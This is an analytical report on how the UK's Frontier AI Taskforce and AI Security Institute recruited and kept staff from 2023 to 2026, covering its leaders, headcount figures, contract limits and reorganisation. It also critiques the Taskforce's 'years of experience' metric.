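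Leading scientists plausibly attract other researchers. Junior researchers learn a great deal from senior ones, and a reference from a well-known scientist helps them get their next job. People considering a move also want to know whether their colleagues would be good. The candidate who expressed doubts in July 2023 evidently did, and used Irving's name to make the point. But Hogarth told that story after Irving had agreed to come, and didn't say whether the candidate joined. The story shows that one person doubted the Taskforce could attract a leading scientist, but it doesn't show how many people applied once it had.

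The hiring figures up to May don't show an obvious effect on recruitment either. When Hogarth announced Irving and Summerfield on 5 February 2024, the Institute had already gained 23 technical researchers in about seven months, or roughly three a month. By 20 May it had "over 30", so it had added at least eight more in three and a half months, or a little over two a month.

This is a weak test. "Over 30" could mean 31 or 38, and the totals don't show how many people left. Someone who applied in February might not have started until the summer. Irving could also have been recommending the Institute to friends since December. Recruiters could mention Gal from September 2023, so the first 23 also joined a team with a known scientist.

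Even a clear jump would have been hard to credit to the leaders, because so much else about the job had changed over the same months:

- At the Bletchley summit, leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. By February the Institute had begun testing models before release.
- The Taskforce became a lasting organisation. On 2 November, Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told the chair of the Lords committee about its move to "a more permanent structure".
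- The Institute began advertising salaries of up to £135,000.
- Well-known figures endorsed it. They included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and also Yann LeCun, a leading researcher who thought the debate on AI safety was full of "wild speculations" and hoped the Institute would supply some data.

Any of these could have persuaded a cautious researcher to apply. LeCun's support may even have persuaded people whom Irving could not, since they did not share Irving's worries. The senior appointments were probably a result of these changes as well as a cause of later ones. Irving left DeepMind the month after the summit, when the Institute had a future and a promise of access to models.

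The strongest evidence that people follow Irving comes from his departure. In June 2026 he launched Sequent, a non-profit for alignment research (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). It is now called Resolution. Its listed founders include two members of the Institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, and more researchers from that team joined them. The founders also expect the reputation of their senior scientists, especially Irving, to attract applications from strong theorists.

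In this case, at least some named people moved when he did. But they had worked with him, which is different from answering an advert because his name was on it. Resolution also had other attractions. It is devoted to the theoretical work these researchers wanted to do, and its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promises pay well above what non-profits and universities normally offer.

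If leaders do attract staff, the Institute took a risk by naming them in job adverts, because they might leave. Someone who applied in early 2026 because Irving advised the team would have had his advice for only a few months of a contract that usually lasts up to two years. Dual appointments carry a related problem, because a professor who can be named in every advert cannot spend every day with every team. The Institute seems to have dealt with this by putting Davies and Winsor in day-to-day charge of the safeguards team and keeping Gal as an adviser.

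Well-known leaders probably helped recruitment, mostly by reassuring people who were already interested. The government could settle much of the question by asking recruits why they came, or by publishing the number of applications before and after each senior appointment.

### Where the six were by late 2026

Leung left both her full-time jobs for personal reasons at the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving had already left to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. Both kept a connection with the Institute.

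| Person | Recruited from | Latest known position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | Professor at Oxford; research director at the Institute when last listed, in May 2026 | AI Security Institute |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Assistant professor at the University of Montreal and member of Mila; founder of Evitable | CIFAR, for the academic posts |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Vice-chair of the Institute; security adviser to the new AI Taskforce; part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution | Cabinet Office |
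| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence | Chief executive of Humane Intelligence, as of February 2026 | Dasgupta |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Head of research at Resolution; adviser to the Institute | Resolution; *Reflections on AISI* |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford | Professor at Oxford; research director at the Institute, as of June 2026 | AI Security Institute |

Gal's position is the least certain. A June 2026 description of the Institute's leaders names Irving and Summerfield but not him. It was written for the public and covers only a few leaders, so his omission may mean nothing.

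The academics may have worked fewer hours a week for the Institute but stayed for more years. Summerfield, and probably Gal, had stayed on while keeping their university jobs, whereas neither of the people who left a company to join was still working there full time. Six people are too few to prove anything, and Krueger and Chowdhury left within months even though they also had outside posts. But a part-time role near home is easier on a family than a full-time one far away, and both Leung and Irving gave personal reasons for going.

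The people now running the Institute come from government. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and long-standing government adviser on AI, became director in August 2026, and that Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in various departments, became chief strategy officer. The Institute still needed senior scientists. Irving had asked experienced researchers to "come and do my job" in his farewell essay, and the search for research directors continued in October.

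## How fast the team grew and whether it held

The Institute never published a regular headcount, so its growth is visible only in scattered figures from progress reports and answers to Parliament. These figures are fairly consistent up to May 2024. After that, the government gave fewer figures, and those cover different groups of people.

### From one researcher to more than thirty

DSIT employed one AI researcher in June 2023, and on 12 September Hogarth told the Lords that he had ten people with frontier expertise. In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister later said the Frontier AI Taskforce had 14 researchers and the department wanted more. The answer is undated but most likely from October, because the Taskforce had that name only from 7 September until early November, and Hogarth had ten people in mid-September.

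At the end of October the Taskforce announced that it had tripled its research capacity, according to techUK's (2024) summary of the second progress report. "Capacity" probably meant the researchers' combined years of experience, the Taskforce's preferred measure of progress. The claim can't refer to headcount, because tripling the ten people of mid-September would have made 30, and the team did not reach that size until the following spring.

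The February 2024 figure could be the size of the whole team or the number of recent hires. Hogarth (2024) wrote in *Third progress report* that "we have onboarded 23 technical researchers", which sounds like the whole team. But the short summary on the AI Security Institute's website, also titled *Third progress report*, has "23 new researchers" arriving since October. If all 23 were new, the team would have had about 37 people by February.

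The figure of 23 is much more likely to be the team's total than the number of new hires. A team of 37 in February is unlikely to have been described as "over 30" in May, after another three and a half months of hiring. In the May report, the AI Security Institute wrote both that it had "onboarded" over 30 researchers and that it had a team of over 30, so Hogarth probably also used "onboarded" to mean the total in February. The team's combined experience also rose by only 18 years between November and January, which would be less than a year each for 23 newcomers. Whoever wrote the website summary probably condensed Hogarth's sentence and added "new" by mistake.

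The table takes 23 as a total. The last row comes from the AI Security Institute's description of itself in June 2026.

| Date | Researchers or technical staff | Average net gain per month since the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | – | AI Security Institute |
| Autumn 2023, probably October | 14 | About 3 | Parallel Parliament |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | About 2.5 | Hogarth |
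| 20 May 2024 | Over 30 | A little over 2 | AI Security Institute |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | About 3 | AI Security Institute |

The team grew at a fairly steady rate of two or three people a month. The early multiples look large because the team started with one person. The final rate is the least certain, because figures given as "over" a number are inexact and the Institute may have passed 100 well before June 2026. It may also have counted a wider group by switching from "technical researchers" to "technical staff", which could include engineers it had previously left out.

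Officials had not been sure they could hire even this fast. At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in November 2023, the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked Emran Mian where the experts would come from and suggested it was already too late to start looking. Mian replied that hiring had begun months earlier. He said the department had "worried at times" about attracting the right people but had been "pleasantly surprised" by their quality. He called the build "very much work in progress" and would not describe the Institute as fully operational.

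### Did the Institute meet its targets?

In September 2023, Hogarth had a team of ten and planned to grow it by another order of magnitude, which implied about 100 people. The Institute had reached that size by June 2026 at the latest, nearly three years later. That is a long time for a team that had promised to hire at start-up speed, but a tenfold increase is still large for a government research group competing with AI companies.

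In February 2024 Hogarth set a nearer-term target of a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The Institute does not appear to have published a figure showing whether it met it. Ilott and Leung reviewed the first year in November 2024 without giving a headcount. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the team of "researchers, engineers, policy specialists and operators" had grown, but gave no number either.

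If the team had kept growing at its February-to-May pace of about 2.3 researchers a month, it would have gone from 31 in late May to roughly 48 by the end of December, just short of the lower target. To reach 60, it would have needed to add nearly four people a month.

Hiring may have sped up over the summer. DSIT's freedom-of-information response shows five Institute technical staff appointed by exception in the six and a half weeks after the 4 July election, or about 3.3 a month by that route alone. If the Institute had hired at that rate from May and nobody had left, it would have ended the year with about 55. But some of the five may have accepted their offers before the election, and six weeks is a short period to extrapolate from. The Institute probably ended 2024 with around 50, and 60 looks unlikely.

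Headcount also didn't fully reflect what the team could do. In January 2025 TIME reported that the Institute still lacked the expertise, infrastructure and access to search the weights of frontier models for dangers. Irving said that if the Institute built a team that could do this, it would ask the companies for the weights again. Most of the people with the necessary experience worked at the companies, so hiring another ten evaluators might not have filled the gap.

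### The committee's verdict

The most favourable outside judgement came from MPs on 28 May 2024, eight days after the fourth progress report. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised the Institute's leaders for assembling "an impressive and growing team" from leading developers and universities. The committee also credited the Institute with a decisive role in shaping Britain's approach to regulation, even though it was not a regulator.

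A general election was coming, and the MPs on the committee wanted the next government to keep "empowering" the Institute to recruit the staff it needed, Research Professional News reported.

The praise deserves some weight because the committee was cross-party and had questioned ministers and officials closely about the supply of experts and their conflicts of interest. But the MPs were judging recruitment less than a year after it began. None of the Taskforce's recruits had finished a two-year contract, so the MPs could not have known whether the team would last.

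The government's reply came out on 10 January 2025 as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025). Ministers answered each of the 62 recommendations, according to Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon. By then Labour had announced a larger change, a plan to establish the Institute by Act of Parliament. Ilott and Leung called this a critical step towards the power and independence the Institute needed.

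A law could also have changed how the Institute hired. If Parliament had created a body outside the civil service, its managers might have been able to recruit and pay people without asking for exceptions, depending on how ministers drafted the law. Almost two years later, the Institute was still part of a government department.

### About 100 people or about 250?

Two figures for the AI Safety Institute's size in spring 2026 seem to contradict each other. The Institute said it had "around 250 staff" in its advert for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, which closed on 6 April. The following month, The New York Times wrote of "roughly 100 employees".

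The newspaper's figure and the advert's almost certainly cover different groups of people. The AI Security Institute's website listed its "100+ technical staff" separately from its policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper's figure matches the number of technical staff, and its report described people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The advert's figure covered researchers and engineers "alongside experienced civil servants". The advert was for a job running workforce planning, so whoever wrote it had good reason to get the total right.

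If both numbers are about right, more than half of the Institute's people were not technical staff. The deputy director's team handled recruitment, personnel, finance, buildings, computing supplies and security. Other staff worked on policy or strategy, and the Institute also had more than £15 million in research grants to distribute. The research team created a lot of work for other people because it needed secure offices, access agreements with AI companies and approval for unusual salaries.

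It is not always clear whom to count as technical staff. Security engineers belong to the operations team, although most people would call their work technical. The AI Security Institute also has people on secondments and consulting contracts, and a headcount may or may not include them. Someone like Gal, who splits his time between the institute and Oxford, could count as one person or as a fraction of a full-time post.

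The same problem existed in 2023. That December, Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked how many people in DSIT were working on AI. "It is expanding by the minute," Donelan replied, and passed the question to Sarah Munby. Munby put the number at about 120 people in dedicated AI teams, in a department of just over 2,000, according to the evidence published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Other teams, such as online safety, also spent much of their time on AI.

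Munby's figure of 120 presumably included the Institute, in which case technical researchers made up no more than about a fifth of DSIT's AI staff that winter. The rise from one researcher to 30 is a fair measure of the technical team's growth. Comparing that one researcher with the 250 staff of 2026 would exaggerate the growth, because the starting figure excludes the many AI policy officials the government already employed in June 2023.

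### Two other teams hired at the same time

The government launched its Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) in November 2023, the same month as the Institute. Trendall reported in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* (2024) that i.AI started with 30 employees and soon got permission to more than double. By early September 2024 it had the equivalent of 43 full-time staff out of a planned 70, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

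The Incubator added about 13 people in ten months, or 1.3 a month, roughly half the Institute's rate for technical staff alone. The Incubator's total included designers and project managers as well as engineers, so counting only its engineers would make the gap wider.

The two teams had different jobs. The Incubator built and tried out AI tools for public services. Most of the skills it needed, such as software development, data engineering and design, exist across the economy, so hiring should have been easier for it than for the research team.

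The 2024 election is part of the explanation. In another answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Feryal Clark, the minister responsible, said in October that the Incubator had paused recruitment for the pre-election period and would resume "shortly". But the election was on 4 July, so that can't explain why hiring was still on hold three months later. The new government had moved the Incubator and two other digital bodies to DSIT, in the Incubator's case from the Cabinet Office and Downing Street, and the move probably delayed hiring too.

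The Institute stayed where it was and was filling technical posts in July and August. It also had the Civil Service Commission's first class approval, whereas the Incubator had no such arrangement when the pilot began.

The American AI Safety Institute is a closer comparison, because its main job was also to test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, joined it in April 2024 and thought he was about the fifth person hired (Reich 2025, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*). The British team had more than 23 technical researchers by then.

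Money was the main difference. Congress never authorised or funded the American institute, so the Commerce Department paid for it with what Reich called "couch change" from its existing budget. He said one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because Stanford paid his salary. American law allows an outside body to do this for someone working as a full-time federal employee.

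Britain also borrows people from universities and companies, but the Institute did not have to depend on free staff. In January 2025 TIME put its budget at around ten times that of its American counterpart. The gap had barely narrowed by 2026. The British institute then received £66 million a year, about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used, compared with roughly $10 million for the body that replaced the American institute.

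The American institute also started later, choosing a director only in February 2024, eight months after Hogarth arrived in London. That explains some of the gap in April. But Reich described a "very small staff" over the whole period to January 2025, when the institute was more than a year old. Even with an appealing mission, the British team could not have grown as it did on leftover money.

### When a two-year contract ends

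The Institute hired many people without open competition, so their appointments could last no more than two years without the Commission's agreement. Anyone hired on these terms in July 2023 would have reached the limit in July 2025, and everyone in the original team of 30 who had a 24-month contract would have reached it by the end of May 2026.

A researcher who wants to stay must then get an extension or win an open competition. Someone who leaves may be able to keep helping as a consultant or adviser.

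A competition is the more secure route but less predictable, because the department can't promise the post to the person already doing it. Someone who has spent two years building tests for cyberattacks should still be a strong candidate to continue.

The Institute has not published how many contracts it extended, how many people won permanent posts or how many left, so its turnover rate is unknown. The rate matters because it affects how many people the Institute has to hire. If all 100 technical staff were on two-year contracts and nobody stayed longer, it would have to replace 50 people a year, or about four a month, to stay the same size. To grow by three a month as well, it would have to hire about seven a month.

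Seven appointments a month would be a lot for this team. The Commission's 2025 list shows 15 Institute appointments over about seven months, or roughly two a month. That is a minimum, since the list excludes people on lower salaries and anyone who won an open competition. Still, it would be surprising if the Institute replaced half its technical staff every year while also tripling in size. More likely, many early recruits stayed beyond their first contracts.

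Leung, Gal and Summerfield all stayed for more than two years, but they were leaders the Institute had particular reason to keep, so they are a poor guide to whether ordinary research engineers stayed.

The Institute's output is a little more evidence that the team held. It evaluated 16 models in its first year and had tested more than 30 by December 2025, according to Beaumont. In April 2026 it published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. A team that had lost most of its experienced people when the first contracts ran out would have struggled to do that. But output depends less on keeping those people when new staff can run the automated tests and shared software they built.

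Managers saw keeping people as a problem to work on. In spring 2026 the AI Safety Institute advertised for a deputy director who would be responsible for retention as well as recruitment. Staff already had compulsory reviews by colleagues at every level, and panels compared ratings across teams. The advert also asked for someone willing to leave a post empty rather than make a "mediocre" hire. That policy protects the team's quality but slows the replacement of people who leave.

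Some turnover was planned. Researchers on a "tour of duty" never meant to stay, and replacing them brings in people who know how the newest models work. But whenever someone leaves, the team loses knowledge of the tests and of the companies' habits that new staff may need months to acquire.

### Who is known to have left

Most publicly recorded departures were of senior people. Krueger and Chowdhury had left by February 2024, and Rajkumar, the department's original frontier researcher, left that August. After that, the research leadership was stable for about two years, until Irving and Leung gave up their full-time jobs in 2026.

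The top civil service job changed hands more often. Ilott, the founding director, stayed for about two years. In autumn 2025 he became DSIT's interim director general for AI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. This was a promotion within the same department, so the government kept his experience. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, replaced him.

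Beaumont was interim director for less than a year before Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026, so the Institute had three directors in about twelve months. At the end of November, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were running it together and signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) as its directors.

The departures to Resolution may have done more damage to the research. Losing several people from the alignment team at once can end a line of work, which is less likely when departures are spread across teams. But a non-profit studying alignment may share results the Institute can use.

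For comparison, Reich said in March 2025 that the "vast majority" of the American institute's recruits were still there. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, and a few others had left by choice after the change of president. This was an early, informal count, made while Reich was worried about cuts to newly hired federal staff. The British government has not given even that much information about its own team.

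### The end of DSIT

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the department that had employed the Institute's staff from the start. Ministers moved the Institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Ruth Anderson told the Lords (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, worried that any such reorganisation would take 12 months, which he compared to three generations of frontier models. He asked for assurance that the Institute could keep its momentum. Anderson replied that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would now attend Cabinet. That could help the Institute get money and decisions, but Anderson's reply did not cover who would approve an engineer's contract extension or whether her allowance would continue.

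Two months later the transfer of the old department was still incomplete. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that ministers had not yet placed a "small number of policy areas", and that some former DSIT staff did not know where they would work. The letter ministers published confirmed the Institute's move to the Prime Minister's office, so its staff had more certainty than many of their former colleagues.

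Some of those colleagues were now in other departments. AI investment and infrastructure went to the business department, and cyber security policy went to the department for digital, culture, media and sport. Institute researchers who test whether a model can hack a network now have to work with officials in another department who are responsible for defending against such attacks. The researchers are closer to the Prime Minister, which was one of Hogarth's main advantages in 2023.

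The move did not change the pay that the Institute advertised. Its effect on the Institute's permission to appoint people by exception is less clear, because the Commission had granted that class approval after DSIT made the case for it. The new department may have inherited the approval or had to apply again, and neither the Commission nor the government has publicly said which. In October the AI Security Institute's website still described it as a DSIT directorate, but an outdated website is weak evidence of internal confusion.

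There is no sign that the reorganisation caused a wave of resignations. Irving had launched his non-profit before it, and the Cabinet Office said Leung had decided to step back because of personal circumstances. But within a few months researchers lost a familiar department, a director, their chief technology officer and their chief scientist. In January 2025 TIME suggested that stability might be the Institute's unique selling point, compared with the uncertainty in Washington. By autumn 2026 it was harder to make that case to someone deciding whether to sign up for another two years.

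## What the years-of-experience figures measured

While he was building the team, Hogarth reported its growth mainly as the total time his researchers had spent working on frontier AI. The total was 3 years in June 2023, when Rajkumar was the only researcher, and over 50 by 7 September. It reached 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024.

Hogarth introduced the measure tentatively. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's September report, he quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as saying that nobody in government could get AI right. He responded by citing the team's total of over 50 years of experience. "If this is our metric for state capacity in frontier AI", he wrote, the team had raised it by an order of magnitude in 11 weeks. His later wording was firmer. In October he wrote that the first report had promised to "hold ourselves accountable for progress" by tracking total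 years of experience, and by February he was calling the total "our core KPI" (key performance indicator).

### Why count years?

A headcount would have given Geoffrey Irving and a new graduate equal weight. Few people had trained or tested the largest models, and the total years of experience rose more when Hogarth hired someone who had. The total was also hard to inflate by reorganising the department. DSIT had about 120 people in its AI teams that December and could have doubled a headcount of "AI staff" by moving some of them to the Taskforce, but moving policy officials would not have added any years of frontier research experience.

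The total was also quick to produce. Someone can add up the years of experience on a dozen CVs in an afternoon, while a team a few weeks old has no turnover rate and few finished tests to report. Hogarth wrote in October, "Effective start-ups send regular updates to investors," and he could include a new total in each update. Publishing the totals also made him publicly accountable, since anyone could compare the latest figure with the previous one.

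A less worthy reason to report total years of experience is that 150 years sounds more impressive than 14 people. The September and October reports gave the years but not the number of researchers, the May 2024 report gave the number of researchers but not the years, and only the February report gave both.

### What counted as a year, and whose years counted

None of the four progress reports defines frontier AI experience. Hogarth wrote of experience "at the frontier of AI" in September, "frontier AI research experience" in October and "frontier AI experience" in February. An engineer who had kept an AI company's computers running might qualify under the February wording but not under October's.

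The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the term "frontier AI" "contested" in its November 2023 paper on the Institute. It used the term loosely for the cutting edge and said it would work on a clearer definition. The cutting edge also changes over time. Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that December that large language models could "barely string a coherent sentence together" four years earlier. Hardly anyone could have had more than five or six years of experience if only work on models like the current ones counted, but a professor might have had 20 years counting any work on the most advanced systems of the day.

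Rajkumar's three years suggest a fairly generous rule, since they probably include his university research.

It is also unclear whose years the total included. In September Hogarth named Gal, who was keeping his Oxford post; Krueger, whose role Computer Weekly described as consultative; and two secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project. He did not say whether he had counted any of them. In October he credited "hundreds of papers" to "our research team and partners", which combined staff with outside organisations.

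Officials were no clearer. In November Sam Cannicott, a deputy director at DSIT, told the Communications and Digital Committee that Rumman Chowdhury was on the Institute's "board", whereas Hogarth later described her as a research director. At the same hearing Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, said the Institute spent its money mainly on people, including "the external experts it deals with". The external advisory board could have distorted the total most. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who could have added decades by himself. Hogarth never said that he had left the board out, but he probably did, because he always attributed the years to the research team.

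### Dividing the years by the people

The published headcounts allow a rough check.

| Date of total | Years of experience | Researchers at about that time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | Over 50 | 10 | About 5 |
| October 2023 | 150 | 14 | About 11 |
| January 2024 | 168 | 23 | About 7 |

The October average is the least certain because it depends on the date of the answer on Parallel Parliament that gives 14 researchers. Parliament numbers written questions in order, and an MP asked a higher-numbered question on 20 October (Parallel Parliament, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023), so the two figures are probably no more than a few weeks apart. For February, UKTN (2024) reported a DSIT figure of 24 researchers instead of 23, which barely changes the average.

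An average of 11 years would mean that a typical member of the October team had worked at the frontier since about 2012. Even Irving had only eight years in machine learning when Hogarth announced his appointment. The typical researcher is unlikely to have had three years more than Irving, unless Hogarth was counting whole careers in AI or people outside the 14.

The changes from one row to the next are even stranger, because ordinary hiring would not produce both of them. Between September and October, the team gained four researchers and about 100 years of experience, or about 25 years each. Between October and the new year, it gained nine researchers and 18 years, or two years each.

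The most likely explanation is that the 150 years included the experience of people whom the minister had left out of the 14. For example, 14 staff with six years each would have 84 years in total, and six part-time academics and secondees with 11 years each would add the other 66. Or the Taskforce may have started counting more kinds of experience after September. The headcount of 14 could also have been out of date when the minister gave it, but only a badly outdated figure would explain a gap this large.

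The fall in the average from 11 years to 7 may reflect the hiring of younger engineers, whom the team badly needed to build and run its tests. Between October and February, the number of researchers grew by almost two-thirds, while their total years of experience, the "core KPI", grew by 12%. Anyone who followed only that total would have thought that recruitment had nearly stopped.

Even the increase of 18 years is hard to interpret. Twenty people who stay in their jobs for three months gain five years of experience between them, so part of the rise may have come from existing staff rather than new hires. Departures, however, lower the total. If Hogarth counted Krueger and Chowdhury at ten years each in October and removed them when they left, everyone else must have added 38 years, and the year-end hiring was much better than it looked.

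### One professor and three engineers

A small invented example shows how far the total can drift from the amount of work a team can do. Suppose the Taskforce recruits four people in a month:

| Recruit | Years of experience | Days a week | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Engineer A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Engineer B | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Engineer C | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The professor works one day a week and adds 20 years to the total. The three engineers each work five days a week and add 12 years between them. Multiplying each person's experience by the share of the week they work would reduce the professor's contribution to 4 years and leave the engineers' at 12.

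The professor could still be the best hire of the four. A day of good advice can save three engineers from spending a month on a test that measures the wrong thing. But a team with plenty of advisers and nobody to write the code could publish the same total years of experience as a team with plenty of engineers and no advisers.

The measure also excluded other kinds of knowledge. Testing whether a model could help with a chemical or biological attack takes people who understand such attacks, but a biologist with 20 years in a defence laboratory would have added nothing to the total. Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist who had also worked at DeepMind, could have added a few years or most of his career, depending on which work counted.

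### How the claim changed as others repeated it

The summary of the October report said the Taskforce had "tripled the capacity of our research team, with 150 years" of experience. The figure for experience had tripled, from 50 years to 150. But a research team's capacity also depends on how many hours its people work and whether they have models to test and computers to run them on, and in October the Taskforce was still waiting for much of both. The government's web page for the report also said "capacity" had tripled, without explanation.

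The claim changed more in the House of Lords on 4 December (Hansard, 2023). Baroness Stuart of Edgbaston, who led the Civil Service Commission, asked whether the government would have the skills to regulate AI. Viscount Camrose replied that when the Taskforce began, "senior officialdom" had a total of "three years of PhD-level experience in AI safety", and that the number was now 150.

Hogarth had not described the figures that way. AI safety is a narrower subject than frontier AI, and someone who spent five years making a chatbot more capable has frontier experience but perhaps none in safety. "PhD-level" does not appear beside the totals in any of the progress reports, and it could mean either years of doctoral study or work of that standard. "Senior officialdom" is an odd description of Rajkumar, a policy adviser. It also implies that the baseline came from a survey of Whitehall's top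 ranks, but it was based only on Rajkumar's CV.

Camrose was probably speaking imprecisely because he was answering on the spot. The bigger weakness in his answer is that Stuart had asked about regulation, and the Institute is not a regulator. Its researchers could advise regulators, but one team's 150 years of experience was little evidence that the bodies overseeing medicine, broadcasting or competition had anyone who understood AI.

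Six days earlier, the Lords committee had asked Camrose for details about the team that the total did not provide. The Bishop of Leeds asked whether the Institute had any ethicists, and Camrose did not know. Baroness Harding asked how spending was divided between people and computing, and he could not say but offered to write to her.

### Why the total disappeared

Hogarth gave no experience total in the fourth progress report, which the AI Security Institute published in May 2024. He again wrote that the department had only one AI researcher when he arrived, but left out the researcher's three years of experience. He reported a team of over 30 and did not mention that the report no longer included the "core KPI" of three months earlier.

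The kinder explanation is that he stopped citing his staff's experience once he had work to report, as start-ups normally do when they have products to show. Under the heading "and now we ship", he listed test results on publicly available models, an interim international report on AI safety, and Inspect, the Institute's free software for testing models.

But the figure's growth had also slowed. It had tripled in the seven weeks before the October report, then grew by only 12% between November and January. At that slower pace, about six years a month, it would have reached roughly 190 years by May, which was respectable but would have made a poor headline beside the earlier figures. Both explanations may be true. Either way, Hogarth had promised to be held accountable by this number, so he should have briefly explained why he dropped it.

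Without later totals, it is also impossible to check one of his targets. In September, just after describing an order-of-magnitude rise in years of experience, he said he planned to grow the team by another order of magnitude, so he may have meant years instead of people. If so, the target was about 500 years, and the last published total was a third of that.

### What the Institute could have published instead

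The total correctly reflected the most important change. DSIT went from almost no frontier expertise in June 2023 to a real research team by the winter, and that holds under any plausible definition of experience. Hogarth also deserves credit for publishing a figure that could disappoint him, and for continuing to publish it when growth slowed. The measure was reasonable for the first few months, but it needed a definition and other figures beside it.

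The most useful of these would have been the number of full-time equivalents, which counts a person working one day a week as a fifth of a post. DSIT could produce such figures, since a minister gave one for the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence in the September 2024 answer on Parallel Parliament. Publishing the same figure for the Institute, along with the researchers' median experience, would have shown their seniority without letting one professor's years count for more than those of three engineers. A breakdown by specialism would have answered the Bishop of Leeds.

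The minister also gave the Incubator's agreed number of posts, which showed how many were still unfilled. The Institute published no similar figure. In February 2024 Hogarth was aiming for a team of 50 to 60 by the end of the year, while DSIT told UKTN that it would triple its 24 researchers, which would make 72. A published number of approved posts would have shown which target the Institute was working to and how far it had fallen short.

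Time to hire would have tested Hogarth's promise of "start-up speed". To be useful, it would need a separate figure for each stage, because a three-month wait for vetting is a different problem from a three-month wait for salary approval. The Institute could also have used those figures as evidence when it asked the Civil Service Commission for looser rules.

Turnover matters more as a team ages. In a group of 23, one resignation moves the annual rate by more than four percentage points, so a count of joiners and leavers would have been fairer than a percentage. It would also have shown how much hiring produced the net rise of 18 years of experience.

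All of these measures describe the team, not the model testing the government hired it to do. Ilott and Leung came closer to measuring that work in November 2024, when they reported that the Institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year. But an automated test that asks a model hundreds of questions in an afternoon counts the same in that total as weeks of work by specialists trying to misuse it. The total also depends on the companies' cooperation, and the Institute keeps some results secret for security reasons. It could still have published how many models it tested before release, how long it had with each one, and how often the company changed something as a result.
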